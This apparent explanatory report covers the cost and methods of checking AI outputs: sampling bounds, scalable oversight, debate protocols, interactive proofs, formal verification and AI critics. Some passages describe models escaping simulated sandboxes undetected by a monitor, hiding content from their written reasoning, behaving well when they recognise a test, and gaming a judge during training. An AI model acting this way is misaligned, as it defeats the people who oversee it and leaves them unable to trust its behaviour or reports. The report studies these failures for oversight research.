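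Mathematicians could bound the error rate with a reasonable amount of work by checking a random sample. If they read 54 of the 400 and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% contained any. At a week each, this would take about 2,200 hours. The result would help someone decide whether to take the collection seriously, but a mathematician who wants to build on one theorem would need that theorem checked separately, because a single error can also invalidate later results, as the withdrawals show.

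Software security has the same problem. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported on a critical review of the ledger by VulnCheck, a security firm. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, or about 22 unfixed flaws for every fixed one.

The backlog is only an indirect measure of checking, because maintainers also have to write, test and release each repair, and the ledger may not yet show every fix. Checking a random sample of about 400 reports would be enough to estimate the share that are genuine to within five percentage points, but each genuine flaw would still need its own repair. If AI keeps finding flaws faster than maintainers can deal with them, maintainers will have to decide which reports to read first.

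### Is cost the whole problem?

If experts could judge any output given enough time, the problem with long checks is finding that time. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that this will be the more central case. Scalable oversight means methods for judging an AI's actions that still work when the AI is very capable. Shlegeris is more concerned about large numbers of actions that people could understand, but only by spending far more time on each than they have, than about actions too subtle for any human to understand, which people often give as the reason for scalable oversight.

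Developers therefore have to choose an oversight budget per action, which determines how subtle a problem they can detect. For the company, the choice is between many quick checks and fewer thorough ones. If a check of *h* hours has a detection rate of *d*(*h*), the bound after a clean sample is about

3*h* / (*H* × *d*(*h*))

The company gets the tightest bound by choosing the length of check with the lowest *h*/*d*(*h*). Suppose its experts catch 70% of wrong doses in half an hour and 95% in two hours. With 10,000 hours available, the half-hour checks give a tighter bound, 0.021% compared with 0.063%. But suppose a carefully hidden security hole has a 1% chance of being caught in half an hour and a 90% chance in 27 hours. Then spending 27 hours on each of 370 programs gives a bound of 0.9%, which is tighter than the 1.5% from spending half an hour on each of 20,000.

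The same applies to training. Shlegeris suggests that if more capable models learn from fewer examples, the best strategy may be to buy far fewer labels and spend much more on each one.

Shlegeris also distinguishes throughput, the number of outputs people can check, from latency, the time they take to check each one. With enough experts, the company could check a thousand programs at once, but an agent that needs approval would still wait 27 hours each time. Slow labels also make training less effective when the model changes before they arrive.

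Shlegeris concedes that the distinction between expensive and impossible checks disappears when actions are subtle enough. If checking one action would cost more than the project's whole budget, it makes no practical difference whether people could understand it in principle. In the formula, *d*(*h*) is close to zero for every check the company can afford, so clean checks provide almost no evidence about that kind of failure. Shlegeris finds actions this subtle implausible for early transformative models, which he doesn't expect to be much smarter than people.

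One commenter on his post agrees with the argument but points to obfuscated arguments as a part of the problem that isn't just about quantity. These are long chains of reasoning with a mistake nobody can find, even with help from an honest AI. Disagreement between experts is another limit, since more time won't necessarily bring two of them to the same view of a business plan.

So far the evidence mostly supports Shlegeris's view. METR's staff could tell that the AI-designed evaluations weren't useful, and someone found the sign error in the mathematics manuscripts within a day. But this evidence would not include failures too subtle for anyone to notice.

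Checkers are also losing a useful source of information, the reasoning that many AI models write out before they answer. A person or another AI can read this reasoning to see how the model reached its conclusion. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) finds that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

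In one of their tests, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take strong students about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six. Recent models were also better at keeping their written reasoning free of content they were told to omit, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The study didn't measure how often models do this in ordinary use.

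For a mathematics problem, the loss mainly makes checking slower. An expert can still check the answer, but may have to work through the problem again instead of looking for a wrong step. If that raised the company's checking time from half an hour to two hours per answer, the bound it could get from 10,000 hours would rise from 0.015% to 0.06%.

The problem is more serious when the checker needs to know why a model did something. An agent might delete a file to tidy up or to hide its tracks, and the deletion would look the same. In another AISI experiment, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can do, while an automatic monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which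 the model refused to try, which made up 64% of Mythos 5.2's total, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

In an earlier report (May 2026), AISI judged that existing oversight methods largely worked well for the systems of the time. It also identified more than twenty ways they could get worse, and more expert-hours would not solve several of these. For example, if a model behaves well because it recognises a test, an expert could spend 27 hours on each answer and still find nothing wrong.

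## Can checking be made much cheaper than doing the work?

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm the answer. For numbers hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply the factors instantly, but finding them can take longer than anyone could wait. If all checking were like this, experts could keep up even if outputs became ten times as long every year.

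A medical answer or a contract has no built-in test of this kind, so researchers have looked for ways to make AI systems supply one.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

In a debate, two AI systems argue about an answer and a person decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One AI writes the code, and the other claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the function's steps on that input, and the second disputes one step, a call to a library (shared code that the program relies on). The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live system runs a different version. A person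 can then settle the dispute by checking which version the system runs, without reading the rest of the program.

The narrowing can be very fast. Suppose an AI reports the result of a calculation with a million steps. The AI states what the computer's memory held halfway through, and its opponent picks the half it claims contains a mistake. They repeat this with the chosen half until, after 20 rounds, only one step is left for a person to check.

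Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved a general version. Suppose a person could check an answer by following a procedure of *T* steps, some of which need human judgement. One debater writes out every step, the other names a step it says is wrong, and the person checks only that one. The theorem has two parts:

- The honest debater can always win with an amount of work proportional to *T* log *T*, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.
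- The number of human judgements is constant, however large *T* is.

If an analysis had 10,000 steps and each took a minute to check, checking them all would cost the company about $16,700, while checking one disputed step would cost less than $2.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how much of the transcript the judge has to read. For a circuit of a million logic gates, one debater writes down the output of every gate and the other names a faulty one. The judge reads 20 bits to locate the gate, then three more for its claimed output and two inputs. This result assumes all-powerful debaters, and a logic gate is much easier to judge than a step in a medical argument.

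The 2023 theorem covers only arguments that a person could have checked in full, given enough time. It also assumes that the debaters can accurately predict human judgements, and it leaves open what happens when people are wrong about some questions. If all the company's experts overlook the same drug interaction, a debater can win by exploiting their oversight.

Checking also takes many more human judgements when people disagree. In one example, an AI reviewing studies of caffeine and learning excludes a study because it estimates that three-quarters of people would find a serious flaw in it. If its opponent objects, human raters have to show whether the true share is close to three-quarters. The estimate has to be very precise because small errors over many steps can change the final answer.

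The precision depends on *K*, which limits how much the final answer can change when the individual judgements change slightly. The number of judgements grows as *K*². At *K* = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, which would cost the company $33 million at a minute each. The number is large partly because the proof uses generous constants, but also because the protocol has to detect an error of one part in 600. Measuring an even split of opinion that precisely would take about 346,000 judgements by the normal approximation.

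People judge these debates only during training. Once the system is in use, the company would accept an answer unless the opposing AI objected, so it would still need random checks to find out whether the training had worked.

### When nobody can find the mistake

The narrowing fails if the honest debater knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the error. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it arose in experiments.

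Suppose a large number is the product of two secret primes, and a dishonest debater claims it is prime. A quick test shows the claim is false. But the debater divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. To show which of these ten claims is false, the opponent would have to find a factor, which is practically impossible. If the opponent guesses, it will probably pick a range with no factor and lose.

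The 2023 protocol avoids this by requiring a complete argument in which a person could check every step. For a large program, that means documenting how and why every piece of code works. The 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues tries to avoid that expense with a different game:

1. A prover splits its claim into smaller claims.
2. An estimator gives the probability that each one is true.
3. The prover picks one and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
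4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until it is small enough for a person to judge.

The prover scores by correctly identifying errors in the estimator's probabilities. In the example, suppose one of the ten ranges contains a factor but neither side knows which. The estimator gives each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. The prover will probably pick a range without one, where the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to one point at most. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from a flaw it can't locate.

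An honest prover is sure to do well only if it has the right answer to every smaller claim and its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the smaller claims can't have a large effect on the main one. A claim that most studies support a drug is stable if two-thirds of them do, because most would still support it even if one study in six turned out to be flawed. A proof in which every step is essential is much less stable. If the prover has no stable argument, the game rejects its answer even when it is right.

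The guarantee weakens quickly as rounds are added. An honest prover's average score is at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of rounds and ρ measures instability. For a chain of a million essential steps, halved 20 times, ρ is 2 and the guaranteed score is about one two-millionth of a point, which is probably too small to train on. The guarantee would limit wrong answers to 0.1% of questions only if the assumptions failed on no more than about one question in ten billion. The estimator's work also grows exponentially with the number of claims in each round. These figures come from a July 2026 revision, which corrects an error in the original definition of stability.

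### Debates with human and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers to questions about little-known technologies, in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. When a single AI argued for one answer, right or wrong, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change.

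Guessing would give 50%. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged the main debates, so the margin of error around 57.6% is about ten points. Debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but it didn't clearly make the judges better than chance. Groups did better, reaching 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total.

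Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for such differences, though a tentative one because it tested only five pairs of models. In each pair, the weaker model judged the stronger one's answers to programming problems and visual puzzles. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no difference for the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge tested the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit of a multi-round debate.

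Debate may be more useful for training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using verdicts from a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%. But in early runs the judge favoured long critiques, so the critic learned to win by writing at length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which could also prevent the critic from explaining a real mistake.

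The accuracy in these experiments was far too low to certify a 0.1% failure rate. The company's experts would probably do better than members of the public who read a few hundred words on an unfamiliar topic, but nobody has measured how much better.

### Proving that a model is nearly the best possible

Interactive proofs can reduce the number of labelled examples a buyer needs to judge whether a model is as good as it could be. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) considers a client who pays a supplier to train a classifier, a model that answers yes or no. The client can measure the classifier's error rate with a modest random sample, however complicated the classifier is. But if the error rate is 15%, the client can't tell whether another classifier of the same type could do better. Training one to find out would take many more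 examples.

The supplier can instead provide evidence that every classifier of that type makes many mistakes. The simplest type diagnoses a disease whenever a test score is above a cutoff. Suppose 10% of people are ill and score below 40, and another 10% are healthy and score above 60. A cutoff of 40 or higher misses everyone in the first group, and a lower one misdiagnoses everyone in the second, so every cutoff is wrong about at least 10% of people. The client can check the sizes of the two groups with its own small random sample. If the sizes are right and the supplier's classifier is wrong about 11% of people, it is close to the best possible for its type.

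A classifier with *d* cutoffs, each for a different range of inputs, needs *d* such pairs of groups. Training it takes a number of examples proportional to *d*, but the client needs only about √*d* to check it, because the client can test the supplier's whole list of group sizes at once instead of measuring each one. For this type of classifier, the proof shows that the error rate is at most about twice the lowest possible.

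*PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2022) removed the factor of two for classifiers that answer yes inside any of *d* intervals on a line. According to the lecture *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026), the client needs about √*d*/ε^2.5 examples to check that such a classifier is within ε of the best error rate. Training takes about *d*/ε². With a million intervals and an ε of 1%, and ignoring constants, checking takes 100 million examples and training takes 10 billion.

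Mutreja and Shafer also proved that verifying any type of classifier takes at least about √*d* examples, where *d* is a standard measure of its complexity. Goldwasser and colleagues found that verification saves almost nothing for some types. In *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024) studied functions that depend on only *k* of their inputs. For these functions, the client needs about 2^*k* examples, however many other inputs there are.

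All of these are simple yes-or-no functions, and none of the papers gives a comparable proof for a language model. Such a proof would also address a different question from the company's, whose 0.1% bound takes the same number of clean checks however complex the model is and whether or not a better model exists. The guarantee is also an average over inputs. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) instead studies interactive proofs that a model's answer to one input is correct.

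### Formal proofs of software

In a formal proof, each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and a program called a proof checker tests every step. To use a proof checker on software, somebody writes a specification of exactly what the software must or must not do, and a proof that the code meets it. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing these proofs is an ideal job for language models. If a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

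A valid proof shows that a program meets its specification on every input the specification covers, so nobody has to sample the program's outputs to establish this. Instead, a person has to check once that the specification captures what users need, which can be harder than it looks. For example, if a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.

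Before AI, few projects could afford such proofs. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives the example of CompCert, a program that translates C code for computers to run. Its proofs are eight times as long as the program. Verifying the core of the seL4 operating system took 20 person-years, or about $4 million at the company's rate of $100 an hour.

If AI writes the proofs, the main job left for people is to check the specifications. Suppose a model proved security properties for 100 software libraries, and a specialist needed an eight-hour day to check the specification for each. Checking all 100 would take 800 hours and, at $100 an hour, cost $80,000.

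Such proofs cover only specific properties under stated conditions. For example, a proof might show that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That proof would cover far more inputs than anyone could test one by one. It would not cover larger inputs, and a program with no memory errors can still compute the wrong result.

A proof that the company's dose-blocking program works would have a similar limit, because it wouldn't cover doses the program can't read, such as those in teaspoons. A proof about the medical answers themselves would need a complete specification of good advice, which nobody can write.

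### Giving the checker some help

AI can also help people check outputs that have no formal specification. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people reviewing requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant doesn't respond. The assistant cited support for its findings. In 204 paired comparisons, it raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and saved them time. In one category of major error, correct rejections rose by 33 points.

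AI critics can also find many mistakes by themselves. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, the worst found 30, and together the systems found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which people would have to spend time dismissing.

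For the company's short answers, the saving is limited. If its experts catch 70% of failures and a critic independently catches 71%, together they catch 91%. The number of clean checks needed for a 0.1% bound falls from about 4,280 to 3,280, which saves $50,000. Even with a perfect critic, the company would still need 2,995 clean checks.

A critic helps much more when mistakes are hard to find but easy to confirm. In the previous section's example of hidden security holes, each check took 27 hours, and 10,000 hours of checking gave a bound of 0.9%. If a critic found 71% of such holes and an expert could assess its findings in half an hour, the same 10,000 hours would give a bound of about 0.02%. The company would have to measure the critic's detection rate on holes like the real ones, because the bound would be far too low if the critic missed a whole class of them.

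People and AI critics seem to find different problems. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) surveyed reviewers at AAAI-26, an AI conference, and the people who oversaw them. About 47% agreed that the AI review raised concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to find, and 49% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. These figures reflect opinions, not measured detection rates. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critiques also included problems that didn't exist.

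Breaking a task into steps doesn't always help. The checklist interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built for checking an agent's work made people faster and more confident, but barely more accurate. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most people asked to oversee an AI that graded tests began by grading every test themselves, so they saved no work. They later suggested concentrating on cases where they expected the AI to do badly, such as tests with full marks or none. That could find errors faster, but estimating the error rate would also require random checks of the other tests.

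Telling a checker that a system rarely makes errors can also make the checker less careful. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked AI-written financial summaries against company accounts. Nine lookups were enough to check every figure. When the reviewer was told that only 3% of drafts contained errors, it made seven fewer lookups on average, and the share of errors it missed rose by 17.5 percentage points, even though it was also told to treat claims about the track record as unverified. The experiment didn't involve people, but they also miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare.

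Another option is to train a model to check reasoning steps, but this also needs labels. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) derives how many labelled chains of reasoning are enough. For a simple kind of checker defined by *d* numbers, about (*d* + ln(1/δ))/ε chains are enough, where ε is the checker's error rate and δ is the chance that training fails. With 100 numbers, a 0.1% error rate and a 5% chance of failure, that is about 103,000 chains, ignoring constant factors. For some kinds of checker, the number doesn't grow with the length of the chains, although longer chains would still take a person longer to label.

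### Which outputs have a cheap check?

Checking takes the least work when somebody can define success precisely in advance. Software can then do almost all the checking, as with a factorisation, a fully formal mathematical proof or a stated property of a program.

Long calculations, ordinary code and reports with cited sources are an intermediate case. If a critic points to a wrong line or a misquoted source, a person can often confirm the mistake and reject the output in minutes. Accepting a good output still takes a lot of work, because a critic's failure to find mistakes is useful evidence only if the company knows how often the critic misses them.

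There is still no way to check business plans, most medical advice, or judgements about why an agent acted as it did with little effort. Experts can disagree about what counts as a good answer, and an answer can be dangerous because it omits something, such as a warning about a drug interaction or a question about a child's weight.
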